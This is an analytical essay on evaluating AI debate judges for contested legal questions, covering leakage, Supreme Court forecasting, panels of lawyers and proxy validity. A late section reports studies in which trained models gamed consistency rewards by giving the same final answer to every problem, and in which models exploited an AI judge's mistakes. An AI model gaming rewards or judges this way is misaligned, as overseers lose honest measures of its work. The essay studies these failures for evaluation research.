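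Changing the names in a case removes only the most obvious clue to its identity. The facts have to stay, and very few appeals can have involved an insured landscaper and a sunken trampoline. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how well models can identify people from anonymised interview transcripts. Without web search, open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of them. With search available and identifying details masked, at least one system still succeeded on 85.3% of a sample. These results are for interviews, but a published ruling usually leaves more traces online. Telling a model to forget the case may not help either. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes earlier work in which models recalled past economic figures almost exactly, even when researchers masked the details and told the models to respect the historical date.

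A model can also benefit from a ruling without recognising the case. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that an event affects much of what people write afterwards. After a ruling on "landscaping", law firms might write to clients, insurers might redraft policies, and other courts might cite the decision. A model trained on those texts may favour the winning reading even if none of them mentions Snell.

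A slight lean can improve a score a lot. Suppose a model's honest probability for the winning answer is h, and leaked information moves it a fraction w of the way to certainty. The squared error falls from (1 − h)² to (1 − w)²(1 − h)², so the share of the error that disappears is

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

If a forecast made without the leak gave "covered" a 40% chance and the court ruled "covered", the squared error is 0.36. If the leak moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

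Some experiments suggest that leakage matters less in law than elsewhere. *CaseHOLD* is a test in which a model reads a passage from an opinion and identifies the holding of a case the passage cites. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) replaced every case name and citation in 406 CaseHOLD questions with invented ones, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. But identifying a holding from the surrounding text is easier to do without memory than predicting who won.

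In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) had a single model, Qwen3.5-35B, predict the winners of 100 recent US Supreme Court cases. They scored each forecast as one minus its squared error. When the model reviewed its reasoning for information from after the forecast date, its average score changed from 0.815 to 0.813, and they conclude that leaked memories contributed almost nothing. But the review could only catch what the model wrote down, and a memory might influence a probability without appearing in the stated reasons. The modest score is better evidence that the model wasn't recalling most of the rulings. If the side that appealed won two thirds of the cases, giving that side a 67% chance every time would have scored 0.78.

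An evaluator can't assume that other cases and models leak as little, and checking is hard. Zhang and Stadie show that comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff doesn't work as a test for leakage. Four of five leading models looked as if they had leaked, even on questions that nobody could have answered until at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, so they forecast events soon after it better than later ones, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

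Stated cutoffs aren't reliable either. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November 2023. It then gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month, though it could have guessed from earlier reports. They recommend using the model's release date as the limit. Search engines' date filters also let later information through, because pages change after publication and the ranking reflects what became important later. Zhang and colleagues gave three models a date-limited search on questions that resolved after the models' training had ended. Later information still accounted for 17% to 19% of the reasoning behind the forecasts, weighted by its influence, compared with less than 1% when search was turned off.

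### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Researchers have tried to predict US Supreme Court decisions for decades, and their results help show what a match with a ruling can mean. The best-known early contest covered the term that began in October 2002. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes how Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a statistical model with 83 legal experts, all law professors or appellate lawyers, who made predictions only in their own fields. The model used no statutes or precedents, only six facts about each case: which court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal raised a constitutional claim. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The experts were right 59% of the time individually and 66% when they voted on each case.

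Katz, Bommarito and Blackman later tested a larger statistical model on nearly two centuries of decisions. Stiglitz then trained a language model on decisions from the 2010 to 2023 terms, including the briefs, the lower courts' opinions and the justices' questions at oral argument, and tested it on the 2024 term. His article compares these results with those of FantasySCOTUS, a website where the public predicts rulings:

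| Forecaster | Period | Votes predicted | Cases predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger's statistical model | 2002 term | 67% | 75% |
| Ruger's experts, individually | 2002 term | 68% | 59% |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 1816–2015 | 72% | 70% |
| FantasySCOTUS users | 2024 term | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 term | 74% | 82% |
| Always "reverse" | 2024 term | 65% | 73% |

Percentages from different periods aren't directly comparable. The founder of FantasySCOTUS writes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the Court has become more predictable because recent appointments have left fewer votes in doubt.

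The last row of the table makes the 82% less impressive. Of the 56 cases in the 2024 test, the Court reversed 41 and affirmed 15. The model correctly predicted 39 of the reversals and seven of the affirmances. Always saying "reverse" would have missed those seven affirmances but got two more reversals right, so the model's advantage was five cases, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18). Stiglitz himself urges caution because there were so few cases.

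The model's probabilities are better evidence of skill. Their average squared error on individual votes was 0.17, which Stiglitz compares with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain that every vote will be to reverse. A fairer baseline would give every vote a 65% chance of being to reverse and score 0.23, so the model still does better, but by much less. Frontier language models also extracted some of the information about each case from the filings, and if their training data included the 2024 rulings, their descriptions could have contained hints about the outcomes. Stiglitz has since begun publishing forecasts of pending cases, which avoids this problem if everything is on record before the Court rules.

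In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) predict every argued merits case from the Supreme Court's October 2025 term. All four came out before the term began, so none could have learned the rulings in its original training. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual accuracy measures overstated their ability. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysing the case.

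The models also predicted too many ideologically split rulings, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later resolved on narrow, technical grounds. In an informal test on the previous term, a popular AI model that had read the briefs similarly predicted too few unanimous rulings (21% of cases, when the true figure was 42%), according to Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*.

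Vote counts can hide this mistake. If a model predicts a 6–3 reversal along party lines and the Court reverses 9–0, the model gets the winner and two thirds of the votes right but has misunderstood the case. In a 5–4 decision, a model that mispredicts only one vote, from a justice in the majority, gets 89% of the votes right but the winner wrong.

### Knowing the judges and reading the law

A judge can match later court rulings by working out what the text means or by predicting how the people on the court will rule. Only matches that come from interpreting the text are evidence that debate helps a judge with contested legal questions.

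*Thompson v. United States*, from the 2024 term, shows the difference between predicting justices' votes and interpreting a statute. The statute in this case makes it a crime to give a federal banking agency a "false" statement, and the Court held that this doesn't include a statement that is misleading but not false. Stiglitz's model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they are generally sceptical of criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse, and Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the statute's text outweighed that scepticism. A judge could have reached the Court's answer from the word "false" without knowing anything about either justice.

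The evaluator can hide the court's identity to check whether a debate's judge is interpreting the law or predicting the court's ruling. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy? (2026)* includes prompts for predicting a Supreme Court justice's answer with and without a profile of that justice, based on tendencies in their earlier opinions. In a debate study, the judge could first decide from the packet alone, then decide again in a separate run with the court's name and a similar profile of its members. Any extra matches with the court's ruling in the second run come from knowing the court. The packet still has to identify which state's or country's law applies and include the binding precedents, because interpreting the law requires them too.

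The evaluator can also test how the judge uses the lower court's decision by telling it in one run that the lower court answered "covered" and in another that it answered "not covered", with everything else the same. A judge that is forecasting the ruling, and knows that higher courts usually reverse, will move away from the lower court's answer. A judge that is interpreting the policy might reasonably move towards it, since another court's view is some evidence of what the policy means. A judge whose verdict barely changes is relying on the materials.

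Scoring the reason as well as the result makes lucky matches easier to spot. Two lawyers who don't know which condition produced a verdict can compare the debate judge's main reason with the court's. A "not covered" verdict based on Webster's dictionary would get no credit in Snell's case, because the court's ruling depended on his insurance application. However, a court's published reasons may omit some of what influenced it, as the experiment with federal judges and the war crimes appeal showed.

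The judge in the invented study is asked which answer the legal materials better support, not how the court will rule. The evaluator can ask for a forecast in a separate run: "What is the probability that the court will answer 'covered'?" Suppose the judge chooses "covered" in the first run but gives a probability of only 35% in the second. A ruling of "not covered" would then count in favour of its forecast and against its interpretation, and a single score would not show both.

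### The results on 60 rulings

All 60 pending cases in the hypothetical study end with a ruling on the disputed phrase, a much better result than a real evaluator could expect. The packets leave out the lower courts' decisions, so the judge cannot simply predict a reversal. The evaluator works out afterwards whether each verdict meant reversing or affirming the lower court's decision.

| | Reversals matched (of 42) | Affirmances matched (of 18) | All rulings matched (of 60) |
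|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 30 | 9 | 39 (65%) |
| Judge alone | 28 | 8 | 36 (60%) |
| Always "reverse" | 42 | 0 | 42 (70%) |

Debate matches the courts 65% of the time, which is more often than a coin flip would (p ≈ 0.03) but less often than always answering "reverse" would. The 95% interval runs from 53% to 77%, so the study can't show whether debate is actually better or worse than always answering "reverse".

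The baseline scores highest because most of the rulings were reversals. If reversals and affirmances get equal weight, debate scores 61%, the judge alone 56% and the baseline 50%. This comparison is fairer for an interpreter, who has no reason to favour reversal, but 60 rulings are too few to support a firm conclusion here either. The court reversed in 30 of the 39 cases (77%) where the debate verdict implied reversal, and in 12 of the 21 (57%) where it implied affirmance. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11).

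The comparison between debate and the judge alone is weaker still. Suppose debate matched the court on eight rulings that the judge alone got wrong, and the judge alone matched it on five that debate got wrong. An exact version of the test used for the lawyers' panel gives p ≈ 0.58. If those rates were the true ones, the evaluator would need about 680 rulings for an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05. Narrowing the interval around debate's 65% to 5 points either way would take about 350 rulings.

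The Supreme Court would need about 12 years to produce 680 rulings at its recent rate, even if every case were about a disputed phrase. The evaluator would have to collect rulings from many lower appeals courts over several years. By then the original models would be out of date, and a model added partway through could be tested only on cases that courts had not yet decided. Such a long study is therefore better suited to testing debate as a method, using whichever models are current when each case comes in, than to certifying a particular judge.

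A study's end date can also affect its result. Stiglitz's model predicted 90% of the rulings the Court issued in June, the last month of its term, compared with 82% overall. An evaluator who stopped counting in May would have reported a lower figure.

### Which cases reach a ruling

Courts and litigants decide which legal questions get an answer. The Supreme Court picks its own cases and tends to refuse appeals when it thinks the lower court was right, so always predicting "reverse" works well there. Priest and Klein, whose theory Stiglitz tests, argued that parties usually settle when one side is very likely to win, leaving courts with the uncertain disputes. His model's forecasts for the 2024 term largely fit this theory, with most probabilities of reversal a little above 50%. That may suit an evaluator who wants contested questions, but the results are weak evidence about the ordinary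 policy disputes that people settle or abandon.

Rulings can also be overturned. A federal statute told federal courts to follow the laws of the states. In *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), the Supreme Court held that "laws" did not include state judges' decisions on general commercial matters. The Court overruled *Swift* in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), so a verdict that agreed with *Erie* would have counted as wrong for 96 years. The evaluator should record when each ruling was checked and whether an appeal was still possible, and correct the score if a higher court reverses.

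Court judges may consult AI themselves, which is a growing problem for this comparison. Judge Newsom did so twice, and he was unusual in writing about it. If a court asks a chatbot what a word means and the debate judge is a version of the same model, a match may show only that the model gives consistent answers. The study itself could also influence the court if the evaluator publishes verdicts while the cases are pending. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the file, which keeps the verdicts hidden from the court and later proves that nobody altered them. The evaluator can also search the opinions and briefs for signs of AI use, but court judges and lawyers don't always disclose it.

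### When the court has the last word

One reply to all these doubts is that a final ruling settles the law, whether or not the court chose the best reading. If the highest court says that landscaping doesn't include trampolines, insurance policies with similar wording don't cover trampolines, and a lawyer who advises otherwise is giving bad advice. On Holmes's view of law, there is no further standard for judging whether a reading is correct.

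This is a good argument for some uses of a debate judge. An insurer deciding whether to fight a claim wants to know how the court will rule, so a debate judge that predicts rulings well is useful to it, whatever its method. The argument is also right about the law after the ruling. But a final decision can be wrong, like the scorer's in Hart's comparison. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that his own court, the Supreme Court, was infallible only because it was final. He thought a higher court, if there were one, would overturn a substantial share of its reversals of state courts.

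The difference between matching rulings and finding the best reading matters if people want debate to help them supervise systems that may understand a question better than they do. As with the lawyers' panel, a debate judge who shares the courts' mistakes can match more rulings than one who always finds the best reading. Training a judge to match rulings would teach it those mistakes.

A ruling is stronger evidence of the best reading if the court considered the phrase itself and had good arguments from both sides. To test how much weight a ruling deserves, the evaluator can show the court's opinion to the lawyers on the panel who voted for the answer the court rejected, and ask which reading they would adopt if they were free to decide. If most of them now choose the court's reading and can point to an argument they had missed, the ruling is good evidence against the verdicts that disagreed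 with it. If they accept the court's reading only because the court has the authority to decide, the question is still contested and those verdicts may have been sound.

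## Reading the four proxies together

The four tests will usually give mixed results. A verdict can be stable and still seem wrong to lawyers, or it can match a court's ruling but reverse when the debaters swap places.

These combinations don't show up in averages, so it is best to look for them question by question. In the invented study, swapping the speaking order changed the verdict on 30 of the 200 questions. On each of those, the judge matched the panel's majority in one order and not in the other, so about 15 of its 144 matches were luck. On the remaining 170 questions, it matched about 129 times, or 76%, which is close to the average panel member's 78%.

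### When the results disagree

Suppose the judge answers "covered" in 19 of 20 runs of the trampoline debate, but eight of the nine lawyers answer "not covered" and most of them consider "covered" indefensible. The judge may have a fixed habit, such as ruling against the insurer before checking whether the policy is ambiguous. The packet may leave out something every insurance lawyer knows. Or the debate may have produced a good argument that the lawyers missed.

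The easiest next test is to give the judge altered policies that plainly require one answer or the other. If it gets those right, the evaluator should check its verdict on the original case without a debate. If the verdict is still "covered", the lawyers can identify what the packet lacks. If it is "not covered", something in the debate changed the verdict, and the lawyers should examine that argument for a mistake. The evaluator should also read the rejected verdicts as a group. In the invented study, most of the panel rejected 16 verdicts. If nearly all of them favour policyholders, a habit of siding with policyholders is a more likely explanation than 16 separate discoveries.

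The opposite problem is a verdict that lawyers accept but that keeps changing. If the judge splits 11–9 over 20 runs and most of the panel finds both answers defensible, the question may be close, or the judge may be guessing. Having the judge reread a single transcript many times will show whether the variation comes from the judge or from the debates.

The panel would accept a coin toss on that question too, so the evaluator should calculate how well a coin would do overall. In the invented study, most of the panel accepted 92% of the verdicts after debate. The judge missed the majority's answer in 56 cases, and most of the lawyers still accepted its verdict in 40 of them, or 71%. If they are equally tolerant on the other questions, a coin would match the majority half the time and give an acceptable answer in 71% of the rest, or about 86% overall. Compared with that, 92% is a modest achievement,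 and the judge's 88% without debate is barely better than the coin.

A model can also have good average accuracy and still give unstable answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Rewording the questions usually changed overall accuracy only modestly, but in the worst cases more than 23% of answers switched between right and wrong. Yet even a highly skilled system can be somewhat unstable. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored chess positions in ways that can't affect who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, which plays better than any person, changed its evaluation by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 20% of positions, though by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%.

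Judges may also agree because the speaking order influences them all in the same way. To measure this effect, the evaluator can give some pairs of judges the same order and other pairs opposite orders. Two judges who always side with the last speaker will agree every time if they read the same order and never if they read opposite orders. If agreement is 80% with the same order and 62% with opposite orders, speaking order accounts for about 18 percentage points. If the debate was sequential, the next step is to run a new debate in the reverse order.

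Finally, the panel and a later court may reach different answers. If the lawyers vote 7–2 for "not covered" and the court rules "covered", the evaluator should first check whether the court relied on a clause or an earlier case that the packet left out. If so, lawyers who don't know the ruling can answer again from a fuller packet. If they now favour "covered", the missing material explains the disagreement. If they still answer "not covered", they disagree with the court about the law, and the evaluator must return to the standard of correctness chosen at the start.

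Suppose the panel's majority matches the court on 40 of the 60 rulings in the invented study. If every question has one right answer, at least one of the two is wrong on each of the other 20, so together they made at least 20 mistakes in 120 answers. Counting the disagreements between two proxies therefore gives a minimum for their combined errors. The true total could be much higher, because both could be wrong on all 40 questions where they agree.

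### Four good results with one cause

| Proxy | What a good result supports | What it can't establish | What can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | The verdict doesn't depend on chance, wording or speaking order | That the verdict is right or follows from the legal materials | A judge who always gives the same answer; settings that suppress variation |
| Agreement among judges | Different judges draw the same conclusion from a debate | That the judges reached it independently or correctly | Similar training; a shared bias; discussion before the vote |
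| Agreement with lawyers | The verdict is professionally acceptable | That the profession is right | An unbalanced panel; lawyers who saw the verdict; questions on which either answer is acceptable |
| Agreement with held-out rulings | The verdict matches what courts decide | That the court chose the best reading, or that the judge found it by reading the law | Always predicting reversal; leaked rulings; knowledge of the court's members |

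A verdict may pass all four tests for a single reason. Court judges write opinions, law schools teach them, lawyers cite them and AI companies train models on them. Suppose an influential court once misread a dictionary and defined "landscaping" as planting, and other courts repeated the definition. The debate judge might then answer "not covered" in every run. Other models would agree, as would lawyers who remembered the cases, and the next court might well cite the same definition.

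Suppose a verdict is equally likely to be right or wrong before any tests, and each good result is twice as likely for a right verdict as for a wrong one. Four independent good results raise the odds that the verdict is right from 1:1 to 2⁴:1, or 16:1, a probability of 94%. If all four results come from a single old opinion, they count as only one, and the odds rise to 2:1, or 67%.

Following earlier opinions is correct where an earlier decision binds the court, because the planting definition is then the law, however it came about. But models and lawyers also absorb opinions from other states, textbooks and popular summaries, none of which bind the court. To see how much these matter, the evaluator can move the dispute to an invented state where no court has interpreted the phrase and outside decisions carry no weight. This changes the legal question, so a new verdict isn't a sign of instability.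 But if the judge and a fresh panel both change their answers, they were probably relying on the same opinions before.

### Testing the proxies on questions with answers

The proxies themselves need testing, which can be done on legal questions with known answers. The evaluator puts these questions through the same debates, rewordings and panels, then checks whether correct verdicts score better than incorrect ones. For each proxy, A is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half. A is 0.5 for a useless proxy and 1 for a perfect one.

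*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had an answer key for its 264 questions, which came from a legal reasoning competition. Each question quotes one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code and asks whether a statement follows from them. Its method is a group discussion rather than an AI debate. Three copies of a model, each with a different expert persona, discuss the question and then vote or try to reach a consensus.

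| Model | Alone | Discussion, then vote | Discussion until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Discussion helped two models, did not help the best one and made the weakest one worse. The consensus rule pushed every group towards agreement, yet accuracy ranged from 65% to 89%. An evaluator who saw only the agreement therefore could not have told the good groups from the bad one.

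Agreement among the votes was a weak sign of correctness. Unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time, while split votes, about a quarter of the total, were right 48% of the time. These figures give an A of only 0.59. They also imply an overall accuracy of about 65%, far below the Qwen models' voting results, so they probably describe weaker models like Llama. Agreement might be more informative for a better model. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the whole group failed on 17% to 24% of questions, mostly because the answer required law that the quoted articles didn't contain. Discussion couldn't supply that law because none of the copies knew it.

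Stability was a better proxy in a study of contracts, at least within each model. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four AI systems one question about each of 93 contracts, such as whether the contract allows copies of confidential information. They asked each system each question 12 times, varying the format of the request. The last column below follows from their published accuracy figures.

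| System | Questions with 12 identical answers | Correct among those | Correct answers to the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 | 80% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 86% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 89% | 50% |

For every system, stable answers were much more likely to be right than unstable ones. But Jev, the most stable system, was the least accurate overall, at 75% compared with 80% to 85% for the others. An evaluator could have used stability to decide which of one system's answers to trust, but not to pick the most accurate system.

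With an answer key, researchers can also learn why debate works with some judges and not others. In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues had weak models judge stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles, with or without a critic. In the three pairings where debate helped, it raised the judges' scores by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 percentage points compared with consultancy. One of the 14-point gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

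In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the two pairings where debate failed. When one of those judges reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models. Still, a legal evaluator could similarly test on settled questions whether the judge looks up the clauses that debaters cite.

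A proxy can also track accuracy on one set of questions but not on another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compared models' logical consistency with their accuracy once the outcomes were known. One check tested whether the probabilities a model gave to an event and its opposite added up to 1. Inconsistency on this check correlated with forecasting error at 0.60 on questions from prediction websites, but at −0.36 on questions written from news articles. For inconsistency under rewording, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.13. For a check on conditional probabilities, they were high on both sets, at 0.92 and 0.71.

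### From settled questions to contested ones

Success on settled questions plausibly carries over to contested ones, because judges need many of the same skills for both. They have to notice exceptions, catch misquotations and ignore the speaking order. In one of L-MAD's examples, a model working alone missed an exception in Article 102 of the Civil Code in all three attempts, while the group spotted it immediately. Contested cases contain exceptions too, and a debate that points them out to the judge should improve some verdicts.

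The counterargument is that a wrong answer to a settled question usually contains an identifiable mistake, whereas the lawyers in the trampoline dispute may accept the same facts and dictionary definitions and disagree only about how much weight to give each. A debater who is good at catching mistakes may then find none on either side.

The Thai bar exam study supports the case against. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and a panel of models grade the same 15 answers. On ten of them, where the grading rules were clear, the examiners and the models had the same level of agreement, with an alpha of 0.75. The other five answered a question on which the rules didn't say how to mark a correct conclusion that omitted the decisive provision. On these, the examiners' alpha fell to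 −0.34, and no model reproduced the examiners' minority reading. The results on the first ten answers did not predict this difference. Five answers to one question are a small sample, but they allow a direct comparison of settled and contested grading with the same people and models.

Poor results on questions with clear answers probably carry over to less clear questions more reliably than good results do. For example, a judge that follows the speaking order when the answer is clear is unlikely to stop when it is less clear. To estimate how quickly a proxy loses its value as questions become more contested, the evaluator can group the questions with known answers by how the lawyers voted before learning the answer. If A falls from 0.80 on 9–0 questions to 0.65 on 7–2 questions, the evaluator should expect little from that proxy on a 5–4 question.

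### When a proxy becomes a training target

A proxy also becomes less informative when developers train on it. A debater trained to produce stable verdicts can learn whatever phrasing makes the judge settle on an answer. A debater trained for agreement among judges can appeal to the biases they share, and one trained on lawyers' ratings can learn to write in the style lawyers like. The scores rise in each case, but the reading of the policy may be no better.

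Researchers have seen this happen with the consistency proxy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* describes a 2025 experiment in training a model on its own majority answers. The reward suddenly rose while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to give almost the same final answer to every problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained in a similar way on science problems correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave "0" as its final answer. It did the same on an unrelated problem about a wheel and earned full reward both times. Encouraging the model to try more answers doesn't necessarily help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if the encouragement treats all answers alike, it can keep the model giving the correct answer some of the time but can't overturn a wrong majority.

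Consistency can still be useful in training if the model also learns from real outcomes. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconcile forecasts of related events, rewarding both consistency and accuracy. On later events, its average squared error was 9.3% lower than the original forecasts' error, and inconsistencies fell by 82% to 90%. Adjusting the original forecasts to remove every inconsistency reduced the error by only 2.8%, and asking a model without this training to reconcile them increased the error by 4.0%. Contested law has few outcomes to learn from, and people can dispute whether a court's ruling was correct.

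A judge may be harder to exploit when the model it is judging has an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports that a model trained to satisfy an AI judge learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and that debate training reduced the problem. But the researchers had to limit the critic's arguments to stop the critic from exploiting the judge too. They used mathematics problems and warn that results may differ for questions without verifiable answers.

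The evaluator should therefore keep at least one proxy out of training. They also shouldn't use that proxy to choose the judge, prompt or settings, because trying 20 prompts and keeping the most stable one is a mild form of training. New lawyers answering new questions make a good final test. Searching deliberately for failures also helps, rather than relying on random paraphrases. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions that would produce inconsistent evaluations, they found up to nine times as many as random testing did.

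### What the authors of the invented study could publish

Suppose the judges in the invented study are three models from different developers that read the same debates in randomly assigned orders, and their agreement has an alpha of 0.62. That is below the usual cut-off even for tentative conclusions.

Three comparisons favour debate over the judge alone. Debate verdicts matched the lawyers' majority more often (72% against 66%), were more often acceptable to most of the panel (92% against 88%), and matched more rulings (65% against 60%). These comparisons all use the same set of verdicts, so they are not three separate successes, and chance could explain the differences in matches with the lawyers and the courts. Stability was lower with debate, at 83% when the evaluator ran new debates, against 90% for the judge alone.

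The authors could fairly publish this:

Most of a panel of nine practising lawyers considered 92% of the debate judge's verdicts on 200 contested legal questions defensible, compared with about 86% for verdicts chosen by coin toss. New debates on the same question usually produced the same verdict, but the judge favoured whichever side spoke second. We found no clear evidence that the judge's verdicts matched the lawyers' majority view or 60 later court rulings more often with a debate than without one.

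They should avoid this:

> AI debate answers contested legal questions with 72% accuracy and outperforms unaided AI judgment, as practising lawyers and later court rulings independently confirm.

The 72% measures agreement with a majority of nine lawyers, so calling it accuracy assumes the majority is correct. "Outperforms" relies on differences that could be due to chance, and it leaves out the comparison with consultancy. The rulings confirm very little, since always predicting reversal would have matched more of them. They are also not independent of the lawyers' answers.
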